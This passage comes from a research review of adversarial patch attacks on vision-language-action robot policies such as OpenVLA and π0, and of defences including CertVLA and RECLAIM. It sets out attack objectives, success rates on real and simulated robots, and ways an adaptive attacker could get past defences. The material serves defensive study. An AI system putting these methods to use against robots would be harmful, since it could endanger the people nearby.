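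π0 lost only 6 to 8.5 points. Xu and colleagues' random patches had cost it about 5 points, and Lu and colleagues give no random-patch result for π0, so optimisation may have added very little.

### A patch beneath the object

DRIFT patches had also transferred poorly between π0 and π0.5. *One Patch, Many Policies*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the creators of LIBERO, reports a much larger effect on π0. Its Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA) uses FastWAM as the surrogate. FastWAM is a world action model, a robot policy that draws on predictions of how the scene will change.

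The attack disturbs the vectors inside FastWAM's action component just before the model converts them into movements. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be those vectors for the clean images, joined into one long vector, and $\mathbf{h}_p$ the same with the patch in view. One version of the attack maximises the relative distance $D_R$, and the other maximises the cosine distance $D_C$:

$$D_R = \frac{\|\mathbf{h}_p-\mathbf{h}\|_2}{\|\mathbf{h}\|_2}, \qquad D_C = 1-\cos\varphi, \qquad D_R^2 = (r-1)^2 + 2r(1-\cos\varphi)$$

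where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors and $r$ is the length of $\mathbf{h}_p$ divided by that of $\mathbf{h}$. A patch that doubled every number in $\mathbf{h}$ would score 1 on the relative distance and 0 on the cosine distance, which counts only changes of direction.

Most earlier simulation studies pasted the patch onto the camera image after it was rendered. Liu and colleagues placed a square patch 25 cm wide in the simulated scene, beneath an object the robot had to handle. Both cameras viewed the patch in perspective, and the arm and objects could hide parts of it. The table gives success rates over 400 trials per policy. Liu and colleagues also re-optimised UPA-RFAS and DRIFT on FastWAM and put those patches in the same places.

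| Policy | No patch | Random | UPA-RFAS | DRIFT | OAPA, relative distance | OAPA, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 48.75% | 40.75% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 81.0% | 56.0% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 74.5% | 45.0% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 66.25% | 55.25% | 49.25% | 50.0% |
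| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 49.0% | 34.75% | 24.25% | 26.0% |

On π0, the random patch accounts for about 17 points of the drop, and optimising the patch accounts for about 50 more. This is the strongest evidence so far that a patch can transfer to a policy of a different design. π0 failed more often than FastWAM, the only policy the attacker had full access to.

The effect depends heavily on where the patch lies. Liu and colleagues moved the relative-distance patch to three fixed spots on the table unrelated to the task's objects. π0 then succeeded 50% to 77% of the time, and the other policies 75% to 91%. At the least effective spot, π0 did about as well as it had with a random patch beneath the object. The wrist camera may be part of the reason, since a patch beneath the object comes into close view just as the gripper reaches for the object.

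The patch's position also influenced which part of the task failed. In six LIBERO tasks with two movable objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second. The five policies then completed the whole task in only 2% to 3% of 300 trials per patch. In 87% to 90% of the failed trials, the robot had handled the first object correctly, though for π0 the share was only 63% to 69%. An attacker could thus choose which object the robot mishandles by moving the same printed patch. Some of the failures at the second object may come from clutter, however, because Liu and colleagues report no random patch for this test. On the Long suite, the source of all six tasks, a random patch had cut π0's success from 85% to 44%.

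### Size, position and the missing baseline

Under the UPA-RFAS attack, π0 had a success rate of 86% in Lu and colleagues' own test and 49% in Liu and colleagues' test. The two tests used different surrogate models, patch sizes, patch positions and ways of adding the patch to the image, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

Patch size alone can make a large difference. When Lu and colleagues enlarged their BridgeData patch on OpenVLA-OFT from 3% of the image to 5%, 7% and 10%, task success fell from 79.75% to 61.5%, 39.0% and 20.75%. A patch of fixed physical size, such as OAPA's, covers a changing share of the wrist camera's image as the arm moves.

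Position matters even for unoptimised patches. The random patch in the 2024 study covered 5% of the image, hid no objects and lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 4.8 points. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, put patches of the same relative size at random positions. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.75% to 49.0% with random noise and to 48.2% with a plain grey square. Since the grey square did as much damage as the noise, the patches probably sometimes covered something the robot needed to see. A result for an optimised patch is hard to interpret without a comparison to a random patch of the same size in the same place.

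### Do the patches imitate robot arms?

Wang and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, think many patches resemble robot arms because the policies rely too much on the arm's appearance. The 2024 study attributes this reliance to VLA policies often learning from a single robot filmed from a few angles. Lu and colleagues treat the resemblance as a flaw in the attack. They think a patch that copies one robot's gripper has overfitted to that robot and will transfer badly. Their own patches don't resemble an arm.

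Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that a patch's resemblance to the robot's hand can help the attack transfer to other policies. A policy has to find the hand in the image before it can work out which way to move it. If it mistakes the patch for the hand, it will plan the movement from the wrong starting point. Any policy that works from camera images should need to find the hand first, whatever form its actions take.

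The attack combines two objectives. The first makes the features of the patched image differ from those of the clean image, with up to three times as much weight on the regions that the encoder attends to most, such as the arm. The second pulls the patch's features alternately towards those of a real arm and those of words such as "arm" and "claw".

Fu and colleagues optimised the patch on OpenVLA with BridgeData images. They then tested it in LIBERO on three families of policies, with a separate model for each suite. They also tested an ordinary picture of a robot arm. The table averages their failure rates over the four suites.

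| Policy family | No patch | Random patch | Picture of an arm | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.6% | 31.9% | 50.1% | 99.8% |
| UniVLA | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 73.5% |
| CronusVLA | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 17.8% |

OpenVLA's failure rate was 18 points higher with the picture of an arm than with random noise, which supports the hypothesis for that model family. The picture had little effect on the other families. CronusVLA also resisted the full attack. It uses several frames at a time, which may help it keep track of the real arm, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that feature.

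The full attack works well on UniVLA, but imitation may not be the main reason. When Fu and colleagues removed the first objective, the failure rate on UniVLA dropped almost to the level of the older attacks. They conclude that without this objective, the model keeps attending to the real arm. But most of the failures may instead come from a general disturbance of the image features, much as in EDPA and UPA-RFAS. The attention maps are consistent with both explanations. A better test would be to move the patch and check whether the robot makes the errors expected if its hand were at the patch's position.

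Fu and colleagues' results also cast doubt on a finding from Wang and colleagues' 2024 study, in which three-axis UADA patches made from BridgeData caused 100% failure on the four OpenVLA variants. In Fu and colleagues' rerun, such patches caused 36% failure, barely more than the 32% for a random patch. Fu and colleagues optimised for 500 steps instead of 2,000, which may explain part of the gap. Until someone resolves the difference, the 100% figure is weak evidence that UADA patches carry over from real images to simulated ones.

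### Printed patches on real robots

A printed patch has to work despite changing light, motion blur and perspective. Lu and colleagues add that a real robot smooths its own path, which can partly compensate for the policy's bad decisions.

Wang and colleagues tested a UADA patch on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a fixed over-the-shoulder webcam. The robot failed in about 43% of 100 trials. The main paper describes three tasks, while the supplement lists four: putting a carrot on a plate, putting corn on a plate, putting a carrot into a bowl, and turning a pot upright. They counted only tasks that the robot could normally do, which removes most of the ordinary failures from the figure. They report no trials with a random patch, so the share of failures due to optimising the patch is unknown. With 100 trials, sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points in either direction.

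The largest measured effect on a real robot comes from Xiaofei Wang and colleagues, whose attacker sees only the opening frames of a task. Their method first finds the small region of the last observed frame that gets the most attention from the policy, and puts the patch there. It then optimises the patch for two effects. One is to move the model's attention away from the objects that the instruction names. The other is to bend the arm's path. For the second effect, the method samples 100 possible directions of movement, picks the direction $\mathbf{d}^{\star}$ that would curve the observed path most sharply, and minimises

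$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{K}\cos\big(\hat{\mathbf{d}}_t,\mathbf{d}^{\star}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of observed frames and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_t$ is the direction that the policy chooses at frame $t$ with the patch in view. In simulation, this attack made OpenVLA fail 59% of the time with 10 observed frames and 81% with 30.

For the physical test, the team mounted a printed patch, 18 cm square, in the workspace of a ROKAE arm running OpenVLA. They ran 50 trials per task with the patch and 50 without. Success fell from 72% to 12% when the robot put a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% when it moved a toy tiger from one bowl to another. These drops are too large to be chance. But this test had no random patch for comparison either, and the method chooses a spot that matters to the policy, so part of the effect could come from covering or cluttering that spot.

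*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a test less open to this objection. Its attack, TRACO, tries to make the robot pick up an object other than the one it was told to. During optimisation, TRACO updates the desired actions for the positions the robot reaches under the current patch, whereas the 2024 attacks used only recorded images. The researchers put a printed patch on a wall near an SO-101 arm and told the robot to pick up a toy bee. It did so in all 15 trials without a patch. With the TRACO patch, it picked up the attacker's target, a watch, in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a simpler attack in the same place. The difference between the two attacks could be due to chance. However, while clutter might make a robot miss the bee, it is unlikely to make it choose the attacker's target so often.

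The remaining physical evidence is more limited. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each with a UPA-RFAS patch, and the robot failed every time. Liu and colleagues report that printed OAPA patches also disrupted tasks on a real robot.

### From failed tasks to harm

These physical tests measure whether the robot did its task, and none of the results above includes data on collisions, contact forces or injuries. Wang and colleagues saw erratic movements in their 2024 trials and warn of significant risks to people nearby. Their concern is reasonable, especially for UADA, which drives the arm far off course in simulation. But some attacks that ruin a task make the robot move less. For example, TMA with a target of zero holds the arm nearly still along one axis, which would usually be safer for a bystander than normal operation.

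An attacker needs a suitable model to optimise the patch on, which is easy to get when the weights are public, as OpenVLA's are. A company gets some protection by fine-tuning a public policy on its own data and keeping the result private, but the OpenVLA-OFT results show that patches can survive such fine-tuning. Keeping the weights private also doesn't stop an attack that learns only from the policy's outputs, like the one by Han and colleagues. A customer of an online robot policy might have access to those outputs.

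Pang and colleagues assume an attacker with even less access, who has only the public vision-language model the robot policy was built from and some typical images and instructions. Their patches caused substantial failures on some policies, mainly in tasks that require locating an object precisely. The patches had almost no effect on policies that used flow matching or whose robot training had greatly changed the model's internal representation. With full access to the weights, DRIFT made π0.5 fail almost completely, so this resistance depends on the attacker not having them.

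The attacker must also get the patch into view and keep it there. OAPA's square is wider than a sheet of A4 paper and has to lie beneath a particular object, so someone might notice it. A visitor could more easily leave a printed box or poster in a shop or a home than in a fenced factory cell. All the physical trials described here used robots that researchers had set up, so they don't show how often an attack on a robot in commercial use would succeed.

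Industrial robots also have protections that don't depend on the policy. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for these robots, was revised in 2025 and covers measures such as limiting speed and force and keeping a safe distance from people. If a separate safety controller enforces these limits, a patch that disrupts the policy can't make the arm exceed them. The arm will slow down or stop when a person comes too close, whatever movement the policy outputs. This protection requires sensors that the patch doesn't affect. A system that detects people with the same kind of neural network might also be vulnerable.

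Such limits can't be used to judge whether a movement makes sense. A slow and gentle arm can still drop a glass, pour a liquid into the wrong container or hand someone the wrong medicine. A force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause a wound if the gripper holds a knife. In addition, ISO 10218 is a standard for industrial robots, whereas many of the tasks in these studies, such as putting a carrot into a bowl, are household chores.

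## Tests of defences

### Image filters

The simplest defence is to filter every camera image before the policy receives it. Wang and colleagues (2024) tried four filters, each at several strengths. JPEG compression, at quality settings from 50 down to 10, discards fine detail. Bit-depth reduction cuts the 256 brightness levels of each colour channel to between 64 and 8. Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of a surrounding square 3 to 9 pixels wide. The fourth filter adds random noise.

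A strong filter also removes detail that the policy needs, so Wang and colleagues measured failure rates in clean trials as well as attacked ones. They show both rates only in graphs, without exact figures, and conclude that the patches still work against most of the filters.

Later studies tested image filters on attacked trials. Han and colleagues tried JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and noise against their natural-looking patches. Without an attack, OpenVLA failed 23% of the time and π0-FAST 14%. Under attack, they failed 90% and 100% of the time even with heavy JPEG compression (quality 10), and between 98% and 100% with the other two filters. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker sees only the opening frames. It succeeded on average 81.0% of the time with no filter, 79.2% with mild JPEG compression and 80.2% with a Gaussian blur.

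Filters like these work better against faint changes spread over a whole image, which compression or noise can wash out. A patch can use any colours at full contrast, so its larger shapes remain after filtering.

### Fine-tuning the image encoder

Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoder to produce nearly the same output with and without a patch. They ran their EDPA attack during the training and used every intermediate patch along the way. Every 1,000 steps they restarted the patch from random pixels, so that the encoder would not adapt to one particular pattern. The training minimises

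$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big\|E'(\mathbf{x})-E(\mathbf{x})\big\|_2^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\big\|E'(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})-E(\mathbf{x})\big\|_2^2$$

where $E$ is the original encoder, $E'$ the encoder in training, $\mathbf{x}$ a clean image and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ the same image with a patch. The first term preserves the encoder's output on clean images. The second pulls its output on patched images towards what the original encoder produced without the patch. The language model needs no retraining, because it still receives the kind of vectors it learned to use.

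The table gives OpenVLA's success rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34.2% |
| UPA | 2.6% | 38.6% |
| UADA | 2.6% | 21.7% |

Fine-tuning removed almost all the harm from random patches and barely reduced performance on clean images. It also helped against UPA and UADA, which were not used to train the encoder. But the policy still failed most of its tasks under every optimised attack. On the Long suite, it succeeded only 8.8% of the time under EDPA and 2.6% under UADA.

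Xu and colleagues don't describe a test in which the attacker optimised new patches on the fine-tuned encoder. An attacker with the new weights could do this, and the robot's task success would probably fall below the rates in the table. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in the training. A patch sometimes hides an important object in a training image, and the loss then pushes the encoder to represent an object that isn't visible.

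### How CertVLA checks an action

A defence that withstands known patches may still fail against a new one. A certified defence has a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a defence from image classifiers to robot policies. Its proof covers an attacker who can fill one region of each camera image with any pixels and can move the region between decisions, as long as the region fits inside a square $P$ pixels wide.

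The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so CertVLA tries a grid of masks, which are squares that overwrite part of the image with fixed values. If the masks are $M$ pixels wide and $s$ pixels apart, they cover every patch up to

$$P = M - s + 1$$

pixels wide. Masks of 75 pixels in steps of 38 therefore cover patches of up to 38 pixels. An image 224 pixels wide needs five mask positions along each side, or 25 masks in total. Wherever the patch lies, at least one of the 25 hides it completely.

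CertVLA applies one mask to the image and has the policy compute an action, $A_i$. It then adds each of the 25 masks in turn as a second mask and computes the actions $A_{i,j}$. One of these second masks must hide the whole patch, so the patch can't influence the corresponding action. The defender doesn't know which action that is, but if $A_i$ agrees with all 25, it also agrees with that one, and the robot can execute it. If any comparison fails, CertVLA starts again with a different first mask.

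Two labels from a classifier either match or don't, but two slightly different robot movements can both be fine. CertVLA therefore needs a tolerance, which it sets using clean runs. It measures the difference $d$ between two actions with a formula much like NAD. Some pairs of masks hide more of the scene than others, so each pair gets its own scale $Q_{i,j}$, the 95th percentile of its differences on clean images. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the first mask $i$ passes if

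$$\max_j \frac{d(A_{i,j},A_i)}{Q_{i,j}} \leq \tau$$

To choose $\tau$, Lu and colleagues take a separate set of clean runs and find the lowest threshold at which each run would have passed throughout:

$$S = \max_{q}\ \min_{i}\ \max_{j}\ \frac{d(A_{q,i,j},A_{q,i})}{Q_{i,j}}$$

where $q$ counts the policy's decisions during the run. They rank these values and go up the list until they have included a share $1-\alpha$ of the runs. Their main results use $\alpha = 0.5$. With 99 clean runs, $\tau$ would be the 50th lowest value, which is the median.

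CertVLA certifies a run only if it finds a passing mask at every decision. When no mask passes, the robot executes the action with the best score so far.

The table gives average results in LIBERO. Certified success is the share of runs that both completed the task and received a certificate. The texture attack repaints an object's surface instead of adding a patch.

| Policy | Patch attack: success | Patch attack: certified success | Texture attack: success | Texture attack: certified success |
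|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, with extra training on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These rates are high, but the results table doesn't include attacked policies without the defence. In the UPA-RFAS tests, π0 completed 83.5% to 86% of its tasks under attack without a defence, about as many as it completed here with one. OpenVLA's 94% is well above the 76.5% that the standard models achieve on clean images, so the extra training must account for some of it.

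Lu and colleagues ran ten pick-and-place trials per condition on a real robot arm running π0.5. The policy succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch, 40% with a patch and 60% with a patch and the CertVLA defence. Only 30% were certified successes. The improvement from 40% to 60% is two trials, which could easily be chance.

### What the certificate guarantees

The proof guarantees that every action in a certified run is within the tolerance of one the policy would have chosen with the patch hidden. It guarantees task success only if every run whose actions stay within that tolerance succeeds. Trials with masked images can make this condition plausible, but they can't establish it for every run. When a mask hides an object the policy needs, the policy may also choose actions that are consistent but wrong.

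OpenVLA-OFT's 94% task completion rate therefore applies only to the patches that Lu and colleagues tried. A different patch might make the comparisons fail, and the robot would then have to act without a certificate. The proof doesn't limit how often an attacker can cause this.

The calibration sets $\alpha$ to 0.5, which allows up to half of clean runs to go uncertified. A lower $\alpha$ would certify more runs but widen the tolerance, making each certificate less informative. It is unclear why the certified rates are so high. With $\tau$ at the median, about half of clean runs should pass, and there is no obvious reason for attacked runs to do better. A small or unrepresentative set of calibration runs could explain the difference, but Lu and colleagues don't discuss it.

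### Patch size and computing cost

A 38-pixel limit does not cover the 2024 patch, which was about 50 pixels wide. The limit applies to upright squares, so a patch turned 45 degrees must be less than 27 pixels wide to fit. A printed patch can exceed the limit during a task because its image in the wrist camera grows as the gripper approaches.

A defender can cover 50-pixel patches by moving a 75-pixel mask in steps of 26 pixels, which takes 49 masks. When Lu and colleagues raised the certified patch size while keeping the mask size fixed, both defended and certified success fell.

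More masks also mean more computation. With 25 masks, CertVLA runs the policy at least 27 times per decision: once on the unmasked image, once with the first mask and 25 times with a second mask. Trying every pair takes 651 runs. At OpenVLA's speed of about six runs per second, one decision would take between 4.5 seconds and nearly two minutes. With 49 masks, each decision takes 51 to 2,451 runs. Running several masked images in parallel would shorten the wait, and policies that output several movements at once need fewer decisions. Even so, the method needs a lot of computation for a robot that has to react quickly.

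### Using attention to find the patch

Covering a patch takes much less computation if the defender can work out where it is. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own attention to locate the patch. Xu and colleagues had found that an EDPA patch draws OpenVLA's attention away from the arm and the objects. The arm and gripper also attract strong attention, so RECLAIM calculates where the arm appears in the image from its joint angles and the camera's position, and discounts the attention there. It then looks for other regions that hold the policy's attention steadily over time.

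RECLAIM selects up to five suspicious regions and tries nine treatments on each, including greying, blurring and filling in the region from its surroundings. It runs the policy on the treated images and scores each treatment:

$$J = \frac{m_0-m}{m_0} + 0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s_H+|\Delta H|}$$

Here $m_0$ and $m$ are the shares of attention on the region before and after treatment, $\Delta H$ is the fall in the policy's uncertainty about its action, and $s_H$ is a typical variation on normal images. If a treatment reduces the region's share of attention from 30% to 6%, the first term is 0.8. The second term can add at most 0.3. For a treatment to qualify, a different treatment of the same region must also leave a similar pattern of attention elsewhere. If no treatment qualifies, RECLAIM leaves the image unchanged. It repeats the full search every 20 control steps and normally keeps the chosen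 treatment between searches.

Zhu and colleagues ran 240 trials with each kind of patch and 80 without a patch. The table gives OpenVLA's average success rates in LIBERO.

| Patch | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| UADA with its pixels shuffled | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| UADA | 0% | 52.9% |
| UPA | 8.8% | 38.3% |
| EDPA | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 54.6% |

RECLAIM restored much of the lost performance without any retraining. Against UADA, it also did better than PAD, an earlier defence for image recognition, which reached 40.8%. (The shuffled patch is a useful control for the attack itself. It has exactly the same colours as the UADA patch but did no measurable harm, so the arrangement of the pixels causes the failures.)

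RECLAIM lowers success when the patch is harmless, mainly on the Long suite. There, success fell from 43.3% to 18.3% with the shuffled patch and from 53.3% to 28.3% with a plain grey square. RECLAIM may be covering parts of the scene that the robot needs, and it has more chances to do so in a long task. The benefit also varies between policies. On NORA, another VLA policy, RECLAIM raised success under UADA only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

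RECLAIM takes an average of 549 milliseconds per control step over a run, about twice as long as OpenVLA alone. Most of that time comes from the full searches, which take 5.9 seconds each. A real robot would have to pause that long every 20 steps or continue with an outdated treatment.

Zhu and colleagues generated the patches beforehand, so the attacker did not adapt to RECLAIM. An attacker who knew about the defence could optimise a patch to disrupt the policy while attracting little attention. They could also place the patch next to the arm, where RECLAIM discounts attention.

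### Effects that persist after the patch is gone

Even perfect removal of a patch can come too late. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) let an EDPA patch disrupt OpenVLA-OFT for a short time in simulation, then removed it and let the policy continue with clean images. They measured time from when the patch began to change the policy's actions more than a random patch normally does.

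A robot might fail after such an interruption simply because its actions had been wrong for a while. To test this, Wu and colleagues added errors of the same size to the policy's normal actions, always in one randomly chosen direction, and gave every run the same number of remaining steps. The table shows how often the policy still completed the task.

| Time from first effect to removal | Long, EDPA patch | Long, fixed-direction errors | Goal, EDPA patch | Goal, fixed-direction errors |
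|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 100% |
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 94.6% | 75.0% | 92.4% |
| 2.0 s | 36.2% | 87.0% | 39.3% | 85.4% |

After two seconds of disruption, the policy recovered in fewer than 40% of runs, even though the patch was gone. After a random patch was shown for the same time, it recovered in 95.7% of Long runs and 93.3% of Goal runs. Clutter, the size of the errors and their constant direction therefore can't explain the whole effect. Wu and colleagues did not identify the cause. The patch's errors may change with the robot's position and keep cancelling the policy's attempts to correct its path, which a fixed error can't do.

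The original OpenVLA recovered even less often. It completed 29.4% of Long tasks when the patch disappeared at the first measured effect, and 3.0% when it disappeared after two seconds. With a random patch, it completed 55.9% and 42.4%. Each figure comes from only 33 or 34 runs, but the difference after two seconds is too large to be chance.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT completed only 64.9% of the Long tasks when it was disrupted for 16 steps (0.8 seconds), so a removal defence has to act quickly. In RECLAIM's tests, the patch was in view from the start, when the first search took place. A patch that appeared just after a search could affect the robot for up to 19 control steps before the next one. CertVLA avoids this delay by checking every decision, but a patch can still influence the actions that the robot takes without a certificate.

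Wu and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT to continue its task with the patch still in view, using the positions that attacked robots reach. They tested it on patches not used in training. When the retrained policy took over after 0.4 seconds, success rose from 7.7% to 47.4% on Long tasks and from 21.4% to 88.1% on Goal tasks. When it took over after two seconds, success reached only 20.5% on Long tasks and 39.3% on Goal tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on patched images worked about equally well, so the timing of the takeover mattered more than the training method.

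No object left the workspace in these simulations, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps. Some of those runs might have succeeded if the robot had been given more steps, or if its arm had been moved back to its starting position before it continued. Wu and colleagues did not test either option.
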